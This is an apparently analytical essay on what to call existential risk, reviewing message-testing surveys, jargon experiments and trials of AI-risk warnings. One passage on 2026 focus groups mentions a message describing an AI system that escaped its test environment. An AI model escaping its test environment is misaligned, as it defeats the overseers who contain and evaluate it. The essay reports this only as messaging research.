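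One drawback was that the name doesn't distinguish between 99 and 100 percent of people dying, a difference that is huge for a longtermist if the survivors can recover. Another, according to Barnes, was that it is somewhat deceptive to recruit people with one reason while privately acting on another.

A researcher at Giving What We Can, which encourages effective donations, replied that the organisation had renamed one of its cause areas "reducing global catastrophic risks" to suit both donors who want to protect future generations and donors who fear for people alive today, not for publicity. An AI safety researcher who is not a longtermist agreed that the wider name would bring in other non-longtermists. These replies largely answer the charge of deception, because the name is honest if people with different motives do support the same work.

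They don't remove the gap between 99 and 100 percent, but how much that matters depends on the project. Preventing a pandemic is worthwhile under either name. But a bunker that would keep a few thousand people alive through one would hardly change the number of deaths, so it looks like a poor way to reduce global catastrophic risk, even though it could make the difference between recovery and extinction. An organisation that builds such bunkers would need a name that mentions extinction or survival.

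Critics have also complained that "catastrophic" hides how much is at stake, since it can describe a bank's loss of $500 million. Adding "global" excludes the bank but perhaps not COVID-19, and someone who thinks of COVID-19 will picture far fewer deaths than researchers do. Supporters of "global catastrophic risk" usually assume that it is plainer than "existential risk". That seems likely, because none of its words has a competing philosophical sense, but no published study has asked lay people to define the term.

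Another candidate in the 2017 discussion was "technological risk", which a reader rejected because it leaves out natural dangers such as asteroids. A participant in Barnes's discussion suggested talking about "caring for future generations". This keeps the distinction between disasters humanity can and cannot recover from, and resembles language environmentalists already use. However, like "longtermism", it describes a reason for the work rather than the danger.

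### The private tests before 2024

MacAskill's reply to Alexander also contained the first reported data on these names. Rethink Priorities had privately tested messages and terms on what he called the educated general public. He reported that "global catastrophic risk" and "long-term risk" did best among the terms for risk, a fair amount better than "existential risk". He also reported that people responded similarly well to messages about longtermism and messages about existential risk, which he took as evidence against Alexander's view.

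He listed the three most successful messages. The first said that the pandemic had shown how devastating unforeseen events can be, and called for preparation against threats to "humanity's long-term future". The second warned that small yearly risks add up to "uncomfortably high" odds for one's children and grandchildren. The third was about ensuring a good future for several generations of descendants.

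A participant in the debate objected that the first two messages are mostly about risk, so their success supports Alexander at least as much as MacAskill. The objection is fair. Neither message contains the words "longtermism" or "existential risk", and both appeal to immediate concerns by mentioning a current pandemic or the listener's own family. Their success shows that people can like a message about humanity's future, but it doesn't show which name to use.

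The participant also asked for a link to the tests, having found nothing about them on Rethink Priorities' website. Without sample sizes or averages, the ranking of the terms is hard to judge. In Barnes's discussion the following year, Rethink Priorities explained that neither these tests nor its other private work had been designed to compare the approaches directly. It described the effect on outreach as very uncertain and was looking for funding to study it.

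### Descriptions without names

Open Philanthropy's *Rethink Priorities Effective Altruism Brand Strategy Research* records a grant of $88,240 for the experiments. In November 2024, Rethink Priorities published three pilot studies, early tests that it planned to repeat and extend.

The first study used no names. About 1,400 US adults read short descriptions of eight causes and rated how much they liked "a movement that promotes giving resources to this area". For each cause, people saw either a moderate description or a more controversial one, chosen at random, so about 700 people rated each version. As in the other studies, Rethink Priorities weighted the answers to match the adult population.

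For AI, the moderate version was "Ensuring that advanced artificial intelligence is safe, through research and regulation." The controversial version was about preventing possible threats from AI that "could threaten the extinction of humanity". For pandemics, the moderate version was about strengthening health systems, and the controversial one referred to man-made illnesses and "the destruction of humanity".

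People generally liked the controversial versions less. The difference was large for farmed animals, where the controversial version called for an end to factory farming, and for the welfare of digital minds, but the two versions did about equally well for pandemics and climate change. Mentioning the destruction of humanity therefore doesn't seem to have put people off preventing pandemics, although Rethink Priorities suggests that COVID-19 may have made such language sound less alarmist for pandemics than for other threats.

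The descriptions differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of any single word. The moderate AI version proposes research and regulation, while the controversial one describes a danger without a particular remedy. A person who preferred the first may have disliked hearing about extinction or may just have wanted a plan. The study also measured reactions to the subject rather than the terms, because none of the AI or pandemic descriptions used the word "existential".

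### Names with and without descriptions

The second study, described in the methods chapter, included both "existential risk reduction" and "existential security". About 2,100 US adults rated names (690 people), descriptions (696) or both (710) on a seven-point scale. Instructions for the names-only group began "Based only on the terms provided below", while the other two groups answered a plainer question, "How much do you like or dislike each of the following?"

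People rated nine names. Besides the two containing "existential", these were "global catastrophic risk reduction", "longtermism", "global priorities research", "effective altruism", "effective giving", "high impact giving" and "positive action". The last was a deliberately vague name that few people would object to, included for comparison.

Here are the descriptions of the names about risk, divided into parts:

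| Part of the description | Existential risk reduction and global catastrophic risk reduction | Existential security |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | "A field that seeks to reduce risks from threats such as" | The same |
| Threats | "global pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid impacts, and dangerous technological developments" | The same without asteroid impacts |
| What is at stake | "that place civilization at risk" | The same |
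| Aim | None given | A risk to humanity's "existence and flourishing" that "is and remains very low" |

Presented as a name alone, "existential security" scored relatively poorly. "Global catastrophic risk reduction" scored much better, just behind the two names about giving. The gap between "existential security" and "global catastrophic risk reduction" is unlikely to be due to chance, because Rethink Priorities later used this comparison in a forecasting contest limited to statistically significant differences. "Existential risk reduction" also scored higher than "longtermism", which did particularly badly.

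Most names scored well below their descriptions, mainly because more people gave a neutral answer when they saw only the name. Neutral answers can lower an average considerably even if nobody dislikes the name. Suppose 20 percent of people give a description a neutral 4 and everyone else gives it a 6, for an average of 5.6. If 60 percent give the name a 4 and the rest still give it a 6, the average falls to 4.8. The low score for "existential security" may therefore reflect neutral answers more than dislike.

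People were more positive about nearly every name except longtermism once they had a description. This supports using "existential security" in a document with room for a definition, but it is less helpful for a headline, where most readers will see only the name.

The main exceptions were "effective giving", "high impact giving" and "positive action", which people liked about as much as their descriptions. Rethink Priorities suggests that the meaning of these names may be more obvious, or that they may just sound nicer. The second explanation is hard to dismiss, because people liked "positive action" even though it gives almost no idea of what anyone would do. A high score is therefore poor evidence that a name is informative.

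### What the shared description can separate

Because "existential risk reduction" and "global catastrophic risk reduction" shared a description, a comparison between them isolates the effect of the label. Let D be the rating that people would give the description by itself, and let N be the amount that a name adds or takes away. The two average ratings are then

existential risk reduction: D + N(existential)

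global catastrophic risk reduction: D + N(catastrophic)

Subtracting one from the other removes D and leaves only the difference between the names. Both names end in "risk reduction", so they differ only in "existential" versus "global catastrophic".

"Existential security" had its own description, but researchers could use the group that saw only descriptions to separate the effect of the name from that of the text. If that group rated the "existential security" description 0.2 points above the shared one, a researcher could subtract 0.2 from the gap in the group that saw both names and descriptions, and attribute the rest to the names. This works only if the effects of names and descriptions add together, as in the equations. They may not, because a name can change how people read the description. Someone who sees "security" first might read "dangerous technological developments" as a warning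 about foreign weapons.

Each label also received fewer than 710 ratings, because each person in that group rated only five items. If 200 people rated each label and their ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two labels would have a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so a modest preference for one label could easily go undetected.

A more basic limitation is that the shared description defines neither term. It lists threats to civilisation but doesn't mention extinction or permanent loss, the two things that make a risk existential in the technical sense. The comparison therefore shows which label people prefer for a list of dangers, but it cannot show whether they know that one term is narrower than the other.

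### AI safety, catastrophic risk and longtermism in Britain

For the third study, about 1,200 UK adults saw the names and descriptions of specific causes, such as pandemic preparedness, alongside broader ideas, such as effective altruism. They rated how much they liked each one. The comments on the report give four of the averages, along with the chance that a person would rate "AI safety" above each of the other three:

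| Name, shown with a description | Average liking, 1 to 7 | Chance of rating AI safety higher |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 6.00 | – |
| Global catastrophic risk reduction | 5.95 | 51% |
| Effective giving | 5.65 | 61% |
| Longtermism | 4.75 | 78% |

"AI safety" and "global catastrophic risk reduction" were nearly tied, and "pandemic preparedness" did about as well. "Effective altruism", "effective giving" and "climate change action" scored slightly lower. "Longtermism" scored much lower, and Rethink Priorities estimates that about 70 percent of people would choose even "effective giving" over it. Its average score of 4.75 was still above the neutral point of 4, so the average respondent mildly liked it.

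The study included neither "existential risk" nor "existential security" among its items. It gives some support for avoiding the word "longtermism", but it doesn't show that British people would like "existential risk" any better.

The broad name did as well as the two specific causes it includes, so the results don't support the idea that concrete causes are generally more popular than broad ones. When a reader asked why "longtermism" did so much worse than catastrophic risk, Rethink Priorities offered several possible reasons. The word is less clear and sounds like an ideology. Its description in the second study was also more abstract and mentioned effects "potentially hundreds or thousands of years away", while the description of catastrophic risk listed threats that could arrive much sooner. The study can't separate the effect of the word from the effect of the idea.

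One participant in the 2022 debate expected "AI safety" to attract more opposition than "AI alignment", a name for work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, arguing that safety departments are rarely the most popular part of an organisation. Rethink Priorities didn't test "AI alignment", but "AI safety" did well with the British public.

Here too, a popular term can be unclear. *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* (2020) quotes a speaker who thought that people worried about extinction had used "AI safety" as a euphemism in years when it was hard to discuss bad outcomes. As a result, according to the speaker, some of them came to deny that self-driving cars had much to do with AI safety. Most people would probably think the opposite. A respondent who gave "AI safety" a 7 may have had car crashes in mind, although the description should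 have reduced such misunderstandings.

People also chose the topic they would most like to learn about. "Global catastrophic risk reduction" came first, with "AI safety" close behind and "longtermism" last. "Pandemic preparedness" did relatively poorly despite being well liked, perhaps because people felt they had heard enough about pandemics after COVID-19.

### How far to trust the rankings

Rethink Priorities warns readers not to change their minds too much because of these studies. The samples were large enough to detect only fairly big differences, and other descriptions might have changed how the names ranked. Its earlier work had found that some messages do much better than others, so a good longtermist message could succeed even if the word "longtermism" doesn't. Judging abstract names in a survey is also different from deciding whether to join a movement. Rethink Priorities wants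 to show each person one version of a realistic advertisement and measure whether they sign up for a mailing list.

It also checked whether its results were obvious in advance by setting up six questions on Manifold, a site where people trade on their predictions. For each question, the table shows which outcome traders considered more likely and which occurred.

| Comparison | Traders' favourite | Result |
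|---|---|---|
| Liking "effective giving" or "AI safety" (UK) | Effective giving, 72% | AI safety |
| Liking "effective altruism" or "global catastrophic risk reduction" (UK) | Effective altruism, 67% | Global catastrophic risk reduction |
| Liking "effective giving" or "pandemic preparedness" (UK) | Effective giving, 62% | Pandemic preparedness |
| Wanting to learn about "AI safety" or "pandemic preparedness" (UK) | Pandemic preparedness, 67% | AI safety |
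| Liking the term "existential security" or "global catastrophic risk reduction" (US) | Global catastrophic risk reduction, 67% | Global catastrophic risk reduction |
| Liking the term "longtermism" or "existential risk reduction" (US) | Existential risk reduction, 70% | Existential risk reduction |

The traders got four of the six questions wrong. If their percentages had been accurate and the questions independent, they should have got about four right, and the chance of getting two or fewer right would have been about 9 percent. But the questions were not independent, because "effective giving" appears in two of the failures, and a single mistaken belief about its popularity could have caused both. Six questions are too few to prove that people who follow this field cannot predict public reactions, but the results are a reason to distrust confident claims about names.

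Both correct predictions were about names that Americans saw without descriptions, and both involved the word "existential". For example, traders expected "existential security" to lose to "global catastrophic risk reduction", and it did. All four wrong predictions were about the British study, where people also read descriptions. In this small sample, insiders predicted reactions to unfamiliar names better than reactions to the ideas behind them.

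Follow-up work by Rethink Priorities shows that a small change of wording can matter. Moss (2025), in *Framing EA*, reported that taglines for effective altruism did worse if they contained the phrase "doing good better". A second experiment, with 1,006 US adults, compared pairs of taglines that differed only in whether they said "doing good better" or "doing the most good". The "doing good better" versions again did worse.

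A reader objected that approval is the wrong target if the winning phrase gives people a worse idea of what effective altruism is about. Moss replied that the phrases tested had already been chosen partly for accuracy, and that it makes sense to use the more appealing of two equally accurate phrases. Nobody has established that "existential security" and its rivals are equally accurate. "Global catastrophic risk reduction" is more popular, but it covers disasters from which humanity would recover, so a speaker who chooses it for its popularity is also talking about something slightly different.

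### The answers in people's own words

Rethink Priorities planned to collect evidence that would settle some of these questions. In *Testing responses to “effective altruism”, “longtermism”, “existential risk” etc*, its project page on the charitable funding site Manifund, it promised to ask people for their impressions of the terms and check for "systematic misunderstandings". According to the November 2024 report, a later post would discuss these answers. A Manifund update on 10 March 2025 described that post as a draft the team hoped to publish.

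The draft does not seem to have been published. The 2025 report on taglines contains no answers in people's own words and doesn't test any of the terms about existential risk. A later update on the project page mentions that report and planned studies comparing AI with effective altruism more generally, but it doesn't mention the draft.

There are therefore no published misreadings to list term by term, even though people have apparently already written the answers.

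## Whether unclear wording makes people less interested

People who argue about what to call this work usually assume that an obscure name drives away people who would otherwise have cared. Communication researchers have proposed that hard words make a text feel difficult, which leads readers to conclude that it is for other people and lose interest in the subject. The experiments on this idea used texts about robots, floods, masks and climate change, so they are evidence about technical language in general and only indirectly about the term "existential risk".

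### What jargon did to 650 readers

In *Jargon as a barrier to effective science communication* (2019), Bullock, Colón Amill and colleagues asked 650 US adults to read three paragraphs of three sentences each, about self-driving cars, surgical robots and the 3D printing of human tissue. About half read versions with ten technical terms per paragraph, and the rest read versions in everyday words. In an example from Ohio State University's *The use of jargon kills people’s interest in science, politics* (2020), a surgical robot works because of "AI integration through motion scaling and tremor reduction" in the technical version and "programming that makes the robot's movements more precise and less shaky" in the plain one.

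People then rated statements such as "A lot of the terms felt familiar to me" from 1 to 7. The average of these ratings measures processing fluency, or how easy a text feels to read and take in. It was 4.57 for the text with jargon and 5.27 for the text without it. The 0.70-point gap is about 0.7 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's ratings spread), which psychologists would usually call a medium to large effect.

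The effects on opinion were much smaller. Bullock and colleagues measured resistance, meaning how much people argued against the text in their heads or felt that it was pressuring them, and support for the technologies. They calculated indirect effects, which are the part of an influence that passes through an intermediate step. Plain wording raised fluency by 0.70 points, and each extra point of fluency went with about 0.3 points less resistance. Each extra point of resistance went with 0.39 points less support. Multiplying the steps gives the effect of plain wording on each:

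resistance: 0.70 × (−0.29) ≈ −0.20

support: 0.70 × (−0.31) × (−0.39) ≈ +0.08

Bullock and colleagues report −0.21 for resistance because they did not round the steps first. A gain of 0.08 on a seven-point scale would be too small to detect in most surveys.

Even these figures assume that finding the text easier made people resist it less. The study randomly assigned people to read jargon or not, but it could not randomize how easy they found the text. People who already liked technology may have found the paragraphs easier and also resisted them less, whatever the wording. Bullock and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot be sure the later steps are causal.

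The two versions also differed in more than difficulty. The plain sentence about the robot doesn't mention AI, so readers who distrusted AI had one less reason to object. Physics Today's *Speak plainly to attract people to STEM, study suggests* (2020) quotes a jargon sentence that called tissue printing "one of the most exciting innovations in MedTech", while the plain version called it "an exciting innovation in health technology". The jargon version's stronger praise could have made some readers feel pressured.

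*The Effects of Jargon on Processing Fluency, Self-Perceptions, and Scientific Engagement* (Shulman, Dixon and colleagues, 2020) found that people who read jargon reported less interest in science and less understanding of it. They also identified less with the science community and were less likely to say they would look for more information on the topics. Ohio State University's account of the study gives the direction of these effects but not their size.

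The two papers report different results from one experiment with the same 650 people, so the second does not independently confirm the first. If chance had put more science enthusiasts in the plain group, both papers would have the same error.

### Why definitions made no difference

The researchers let about half the participants see definitions. When readers of the jargon version moved the mouse over an underlined term, a box showed the wording from the plain version. The definitions made no measurable difference to how easy the paragraphs felt to read.

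Hillary Shulman, who led the 2020 study, thinks hard words signal to readers that they don't belong. "You can tell them what the terms mean, but it doesn't matter," she told the university. In her view, readers have already decided that the text isn't for them before they reach the definition.

A simpler explanation is that people did not use the links to the definitions, as Shulman has also said. If so, most of the group given definitions read the same text as the group without them, and the two groups' ratings should have been the same. People may have ignored the definitions because they had given up, or because they wanted to finish a survey that took about 20 minutes.

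The fluency scale may also have missed some benefit. Someone who learns from a pop-up box that "laparoscopy" is a kind of surgery can still truthfully say that the word did not feel familiar.

The plain version had the definitions written into the text, and people found it easier, so the result doesn't show that explaining a term is useless. The texts tested here didn't include a sentence that uses a term and explains it straight away, which is how a careful speaker would introduce "existential risk".

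### Whether readers feel left out

*Left Out* (Schnepf, Lux and colleagues, 2021) tested whether difficult language makes people feel excluded. In the study, 605 US adults read either a simple or a complex text on why masks slow the spread of COVID-19. An earlier test with students had confirmed that the complex text was harder to read. The adults then rated how rejected, devalued, powerless or invisible they felt on a nine-point scale. The average was 3.14 for the complex text and 2.98 for the simple one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Trust in the text and willingness to wear a mask were almost identical in the two groups.

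The complex text did raise feelings of exclusion, by 0.70 points, among people with a strong tendency to suspect secret plots by powerful groups. But Schnepf and colleagues had not planned this analysis. They also measured the tendency after people had read the text. It was slightly stronger among those who read the simple version, so which version people read may have affected the measure.

These results are evidence against the idea that hard language makes people in general feel shut out. They are weaker evidence against the milder idea that it makes people lose interest, because a person can think "I'm not really a science person" and stop reading without feeling rejected or invisible.

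People may also mind difficult wording less when they badly want the information. For *Don't dumb it down*, Shulman and Bullock (2020) gave 393 US adults texts about COVID-19, flood risk or federal emergency policy, with or without jargon, in March and April 2020. Jargon lowered fluency by 0.74 points for emergency policy and 0.47 for floods, but had no clear effect for COVID-19. Shulman and Bullock attribute the difference to urgency, since people frightened of a disease will put up with hard words to learn about it. Weeks of news coverage may also have made some of the COVID-19 terms familiar.

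If urgency is the reason, the term "existential risk" should do little to reduce interest among people who are already worried about humanity's survival. It would mainly put off people who have not thought about it, whom a campaign most needs to reach.

A result of the same experiment that gets less attention is that, among people who found the texts equally easy, those who had read jargon resisted the message less and considered it more credible. The table combines this direct effect on resistance with the indirect effect through difficulty. A positive number means jargon increased resistance.

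| Topic | Through difficulty | Apart from difficulty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency policy | +0.41 | −0.29 | +0.12 |
| Flood risk | +0.26 | −0.29 | −0.03 |
| COVID-19 | −0.06 | −0.29 | −0.35 |

The totals are rough because Shulman and Bullock estimated a single direct effect for all three topics. Still, jargon seems to have changed overall resistance very little for floods and not much for emergency policy. Their conclusion that jargon reduced persuasion for the two less urgent topics fits the indirect effect through difficulty better than the total effect. The 2019 paper gives only indirect effects, so jargon could have had a similar direct benefit there that the paper doesn't report.

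Cruz and Lombrozo (2025), in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, studied why jargon helps in nine experiments with 6,698 people. Some participants read circular explanations, which only restate the thing they are supposed to explain. Adding technical terms made these explanations more satisfying, but no easier to understand. For example, people were more satisfied to read that scented candles lead to bladder cancer through "changes in base excision repair mechanisms" than to read just that candles lead to cancer. They assumed that the unfamiliar phrase filled the gap in the explanation. Invented words had the same effect.

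Jargon did not make complete explanations more satisfying, and it lowered satisfaction when it replaced plain words. The benefit of jargon also shrank when people had to answer a question about the explanation or write one of their own. An obscure term might therefore impress people in a slogan but not in a conversation. There is little sign that "existential security" impresses people even as a slogan, since Americans who saw only the name rated it relatively poorly.

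### Whether clearer wording changes what people do

Reinsberg and colleagues tested the suggestions for clearer wording from the American climate interviews. They registered their main analyses in advance and randomly gave 285 people sentences with either the original or the altered wording. "Carbon dioxide removal", for example, became "removing carbon dioxide from the air". Participants rated how easy each term was to understand, defined it and said how confident they were in their definition. At the end, they rated how likely they were to do 11 things for the environment, such as taking public transport or using less disposable tableware.

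The clearer wording improved understanding. Definitions scored 0.66 on average, where 1 is fully correct, compared with 0.54 for the original wording. People also found the clearer wording easier (5.17 against 4.83 out of 7) and felt more confident (4.84 against 4.40). But the gains were uneven. In the table, "yes" means the improvement passed a strict test that allows for eight comparisons, and "perhaps" means it would have passed only an ordinary test.

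| Term | Felt easier | Better definitions | More confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide removal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tipping point | Yes | Yes | Perhaps |
| Adaptation | Yes | No | No |
| Carbon neutral | No | Perhaps | No |
| Unprecedented transition | No | Perhaps | No |
| Sustainable development | No | Perhaps | No |
| Mitigation | No | No | Perhaps |
| Abrupt change | No | No | Perhaps |

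The clearest success was the wording that answered the obvious question of where the carbon dioxide would be removed from. "Adaptation" felt easier after the researchers added "like adjusting to climate change", but people did not define it any better. A writer who asked readers only whether the new sentence was clearer would have counted that change as a success.

Intentions to act were only slightly higher with the clearer wording, averaging 5.33 compared with 5.18 with the original. This difference of 0.13 standard deviations could be due to chance.

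This is weak evidence that wording has no effect. With 285 participants, the researchers had a 90 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.39 standard deviations, or about 0.4 points on the seven-point scale. Their chance of detecting a difference of 0.13 standard deviations was about 20 percent, and raising it to 90 percent would take roughly 2,500 people. The data were about 2.5 times as likely if wording made no difference as if it made some, which Reinsberg and colleagues call only anecdotal evidence.

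The result doesn't contradict the experiment with 650 adults either. The indirect effect on support in that experiment was about 0.07 standard deviations, and detecting a difference that small between two groups would take nearly 8,000 participants.

There are good reasons to expect intentions to be hard to change. Learning what a tipping point is doesn't teach people anything about everyday choices involving buses or tableware. Reinsberg and colleagues suggest that people may not connect such choices with the larger problem, and that personal values may matter much more than understanding. The average intention was already above 5 out of 7, which left limited room for improvement. The participants were mostly students, with an average age of 26. The survey was in English but 219 of them were from Germany, so some of their difficulties may have come from reading a foreign language rather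 than from climate jargon.

Intending to take the bus is also very different from being interested in a subject. Wanting to find out more is a closer measure of interest, and the evidence on it is mixed. In *A new dimension of simplified science communication*, Salzmann, Walther and Kaspar (2025) showed 179 people animated summaries of scientific studies. The plain-language videos were easier to understand, but people who watched them were no more likely to say they would look for further information or react on social media. With so few participants, the study could have missed a modest effect. Salzmann and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison (Kerwer et al., 2021) in which plain summaries of psychology papers did make people more interested in reading the full study.

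Difficult wording can even prompt questions. In Bullock and Tiffany Bisbey's research on office jargon, older workers found the jargon harder to process than younger workers did but were more likely to plan to ask for more information, according to University of Florida's *Workplace jargon hurts employee morale, collaboration, study finds*. This somewhat supports the argument that a technical-sounding name leads people to look it up. However, employees usually need to understand a message from work, while someone who sees "existential risk" in a headline can just read something else.

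### Whether plain wording makes people overconfident

Making a text easier could also lead readers to trust its scientific claims too readily, a tendency psychologists call the "easiness effect." *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims* (2021) describes a 2012 experiment in which people read arguments about medical questions, with the technical terms either left in or translated. Readers of the translated versions agreed more with the claims, felt surer of their own judgment and had less desire to consult an expert, even though the questions were just as complicated in both versions.

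*Jargon avoidance in the public communication of science* (Fick, Rudolph and Hendriks, 2025), the largest recent test of whether plain wording makes readers overconfident, gave 1,192 people texts with different amounts of jargon. Avoiding jargon did not make readers overestimate their ability to judge the claims or make the author seem less expert. It made the author seem more honest and better intentioned. If plain wording did make readers overconfident, a plain description of existential risk might persuade people that they could judge the chance of an engineered pandemic for themselves.

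Salzmann and colleagues did find the easiness effect in their videos. Viewers of the plain versions were more confident that they could evaluate the studies, but they also found the studies easier to understand, so some of that confidence may have been justified. The effect may also depend on the listener's beliefs. In the 2021 paper's experiment, with 43 German students who were convinced that humans cause climate change, easy wording made a difference only when the claim agreed with what they already thought. The risk of overconfidence is therefore a weak reason to keep an obscure term.

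### Familiar words with an unfamiliar sense

Most people know the word "risk" and have come across "existential", so many will read "existential risk" without feeling the difficulty that a word like "laparoscopy" can cause. A news story about existential risk may also contain only one technical term, whereas participants in the Ohio State experiment read 30 in nine sentences.

In a more relevant experiment, 209 people were given an article about a trial of a lung cancer drug, with or without terms about scientific method such as "causality", "random assignment" and "ecological validity". These are mostly ordinary words, but some have a special sense. "Ecological validity", for instance, means how well a study's results apply to real life. Overall, the terms made no clear difference to how easy the article felt, although the sample was too small to rule out a modest effect.

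The results seemed to vary with politics. The terms lowered fluency by 0.56 points on a seven-point scale among liberals and raised it by 0.27 points among conservatives, though the increase could be due to chance. The researchers speculate that conservatives had more confidence in their ability to do research. But the difference between the two groups was barely statistically significant, and it comes from a single article and a sample that was less than a third conservative. It would be rash to choose a name for existential risk on that basis.

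The proposed chain probably applies best to people who notice that they don't understand "existential", like the Swedish interviewees who said at first that they didn't understand the word. It doesn't apply to people who think they know what the word means, because nothing feels difficult to them. They could still lose interest because they misunderstand the topic. For example, someone who thinks a public lecture on existential risk is about the meaning of life may stay at home, even though they found the title easy to read. A clearer title might attract that person without being rated any easier to read, so experiments on difficult words can't be used to estimate the size of this loss. It depends on how many people misread the term, which nobody has measured.

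Researchers could test whether the term "existential risk" affects both understanding and interest by giving people the same article with the term unexplained, with it explained in the same sentence, or with a plain description in its place. Readers would rate how easy the article felt, say what it was about in their own words, and choose whether to open a link to further reading. Comparing the first two versions would show what an explanation adds. Results from the third would be harder to interpret, because a plain description has to mention human extinction, and people may react to that idea as much as to the clearer wording.

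## Whether people turn away from the term or from the subject

Some people might skip a lecture on existential risk because they misread the title. Others may understand it but care more about climate change, or not want to spend an evening thinking about everyone dying. A clearer title would help only with those who misread it, and it could even put off people who dislike the subject but might have come if the title had been vaguer.

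The liking scores in *Testing framings of EA and longtermism* and the experiments on jargon can't show whether people turn away from the term or from the subject. Research on warnings about AI comes closer, although most of it concerns the idea of extinction, not the term "existential risk".

### A contest between messages

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2025 survey in which 1,063 US adults compared 18 short messages about AI, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, people saw four messages chosen at random and picked the best and the worst. Each person saw each message about three times.

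Messages about jobs and children scored highest on average, and messages about existential risk scored lowest. Existential risk came last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and Scala work at the Seismic Foundation, which researches how to engage the public on AI. Their co-authors work at Blue State, a communications agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. All four accept that AI could cause human extinction. But they had already concluded from psychology and opinion polls that messages about existential risk would do badly, and they present the test as confirming this.

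The researchers use "existential risk" as their name for a theme, and the result is little evidence of how people react to those words. In their discussion, they quote only one of the 18 messages, which is about mental health, and don't consider whether the term affected anyone's choice. Even if all three messages on existential risk contained the term, they would differ from the messages about jobs in subject as well as wording.

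The mental health message that Trippenbach and colleagues do quote, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore", did so badly that it pulled down the average for its theme. People picked the other two mental health messages as best and worst about equally often. The researchers kept the messages as similar in length as they could, but one poorly written message can still easily lower the average for a theme with only three.

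Asking people to pick the best and worst messages also only produces a ranking. Someone who would sign a petition after reading any of the 18 messages and someone who would never sign one would give identical answers if both preferred the messages about jobs and liked the ones about extinction least. The test suggests that extinction is a weaker opening than jobs, but it cannot show that extinction leaves people unmoved or drives them away. That would require a comparison with people who saw no message.

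It isn't entirely clear what people were ranking, either. The paper describes the best message both as the most compelling and as the most likely to make someone act, for example by contacting a representative. A message can be compelling without leading to that kind of action. In the researchers' focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, often because they thought it was up to them to retrain.

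Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three reasons why warnings of extinction might fail: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives. They acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence of any of these effects in the case of AI. Lack of personal connection fits their results better than avoidance of death does, because messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about inequality and mental health.

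### Whether the ranking predicts action

A later British trial had a similar result for extinction. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 post on the discussion site LessWrong, describes the trial. Social Change Lab, a group that studies social movements, randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms from AI, then measured their willingness to act. On an index where environmental harms scored 100, jobs scored 58, harms to relationships 38 and human extinction 14.

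The post doesn't explain how the index works, so a score of 14 may not mean that 14 percent of people would act. Jobs was the strongest theme in the American test but scored only modestly here, which suggests that the rankings depend on the country, the wording or the way researchers measure willingness. But extinction came last in both, so its poor performance is less likely to be the result of three badly written American messages.

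Social Change Lab planned to measure real behaviour as well as intentions. Its Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, lists signing a petition and joining a campaign group as possible outcomes. Over a quarter of the trial's participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, but the post gives only this overall figure, so it doesn't show whether people who read about extinction signed less often than the others.

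The post also compares a London protest about extinction from AI, which drew around 300 people, with a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town, which collected more than 1,800 signatures. Signing a petition takes much less effort than travelling to a protest, so the comparison exaggerates the difference. But the post also cites ControlAI, a campaign group that used the danger of catastrophe to persuade more than 100 British parliamentarians to back AI safety measures publicly. Politicians are a lay audience too, and the subject evidently wasn't too abstract or frightening to win their support.

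According to the post, the Seismic Foundation found that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67 to 36 percent in two years, despite more warnings. Trippenbach and colleagues cite the foundation's research as evidence that such concern was holding steady at around 60 percent. The figures may come from different questions. Even if concern did fall, that would not show that the warnings caused it. The Quinnipiac poll also suggests that concern was widespread among Americans in September 2026.

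Mentioning extinction may also work better later in a message than at the start. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups from July and August 2026, in which conservative and liberal Americans reacted continuously to what they heard. A persuasive case for safety rules began with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, then described an AI system that had escaped its test environment, and ended with future catastrophes. This result suggests that campaigners can mention catastrophe without losing their audience, though it doesn't prove that a different order would have failed.

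### What people say when they reject the warning

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement signed by prominent AI scientists and company leaders. It said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. In a Rethink Priorities survey, 59 percent of Americans agreed with the statement and 26 percent disagreed.

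Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* showed the statement to a new online sample of 1,101 US adults, asked them to explain their answers, and sorted the explanations of the 342 who disagreed. One explanation could contain several reasons, so the percentages in the table overlap.

| Reason | Share of those who disagreed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% | "I think there are much more pressing issues than AI" |
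| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% | "The risk of extinction from A.I. is overblown" |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% | "It is unlikely to happen anytime soon" |
| Humans will stay in control | 8.8% | "AI will always rely on humans" |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% | "I think AI technology should be embraced" |
| AI isn't capable enough | 5% | "I don't think that AI can have consciousness" |
| The fear is science fiction | 2.9% | "these people watch a little too many sci fi movies" |

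The most common answer is disagreement. For example, someone might write that climate change will make humanity extinct much sooner than AI could. That person has understood that the statement is about extinction and has compared two possible causes. Evidence about the size of each danger might change their ranking.

Some of these people may still have rejected a stronger claim than the signatories meant to make. "Alongside" could mean that AI is as important as nuclear war, that it belongs in the same broad class, or just that governments should include it among the dangers they work on. Several people objected that AI was not as bad as nuclear war, but Rethink Priorities notes that such people might support action on AI despite rejecting the statement.

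Other answers contain likely mistakes about AI, such as the belief that a computer program can do only what its programmers tell it to do, or that it could not be dangerous without emotions. A person could believe either of these and still know exactly what "existential risk" means.

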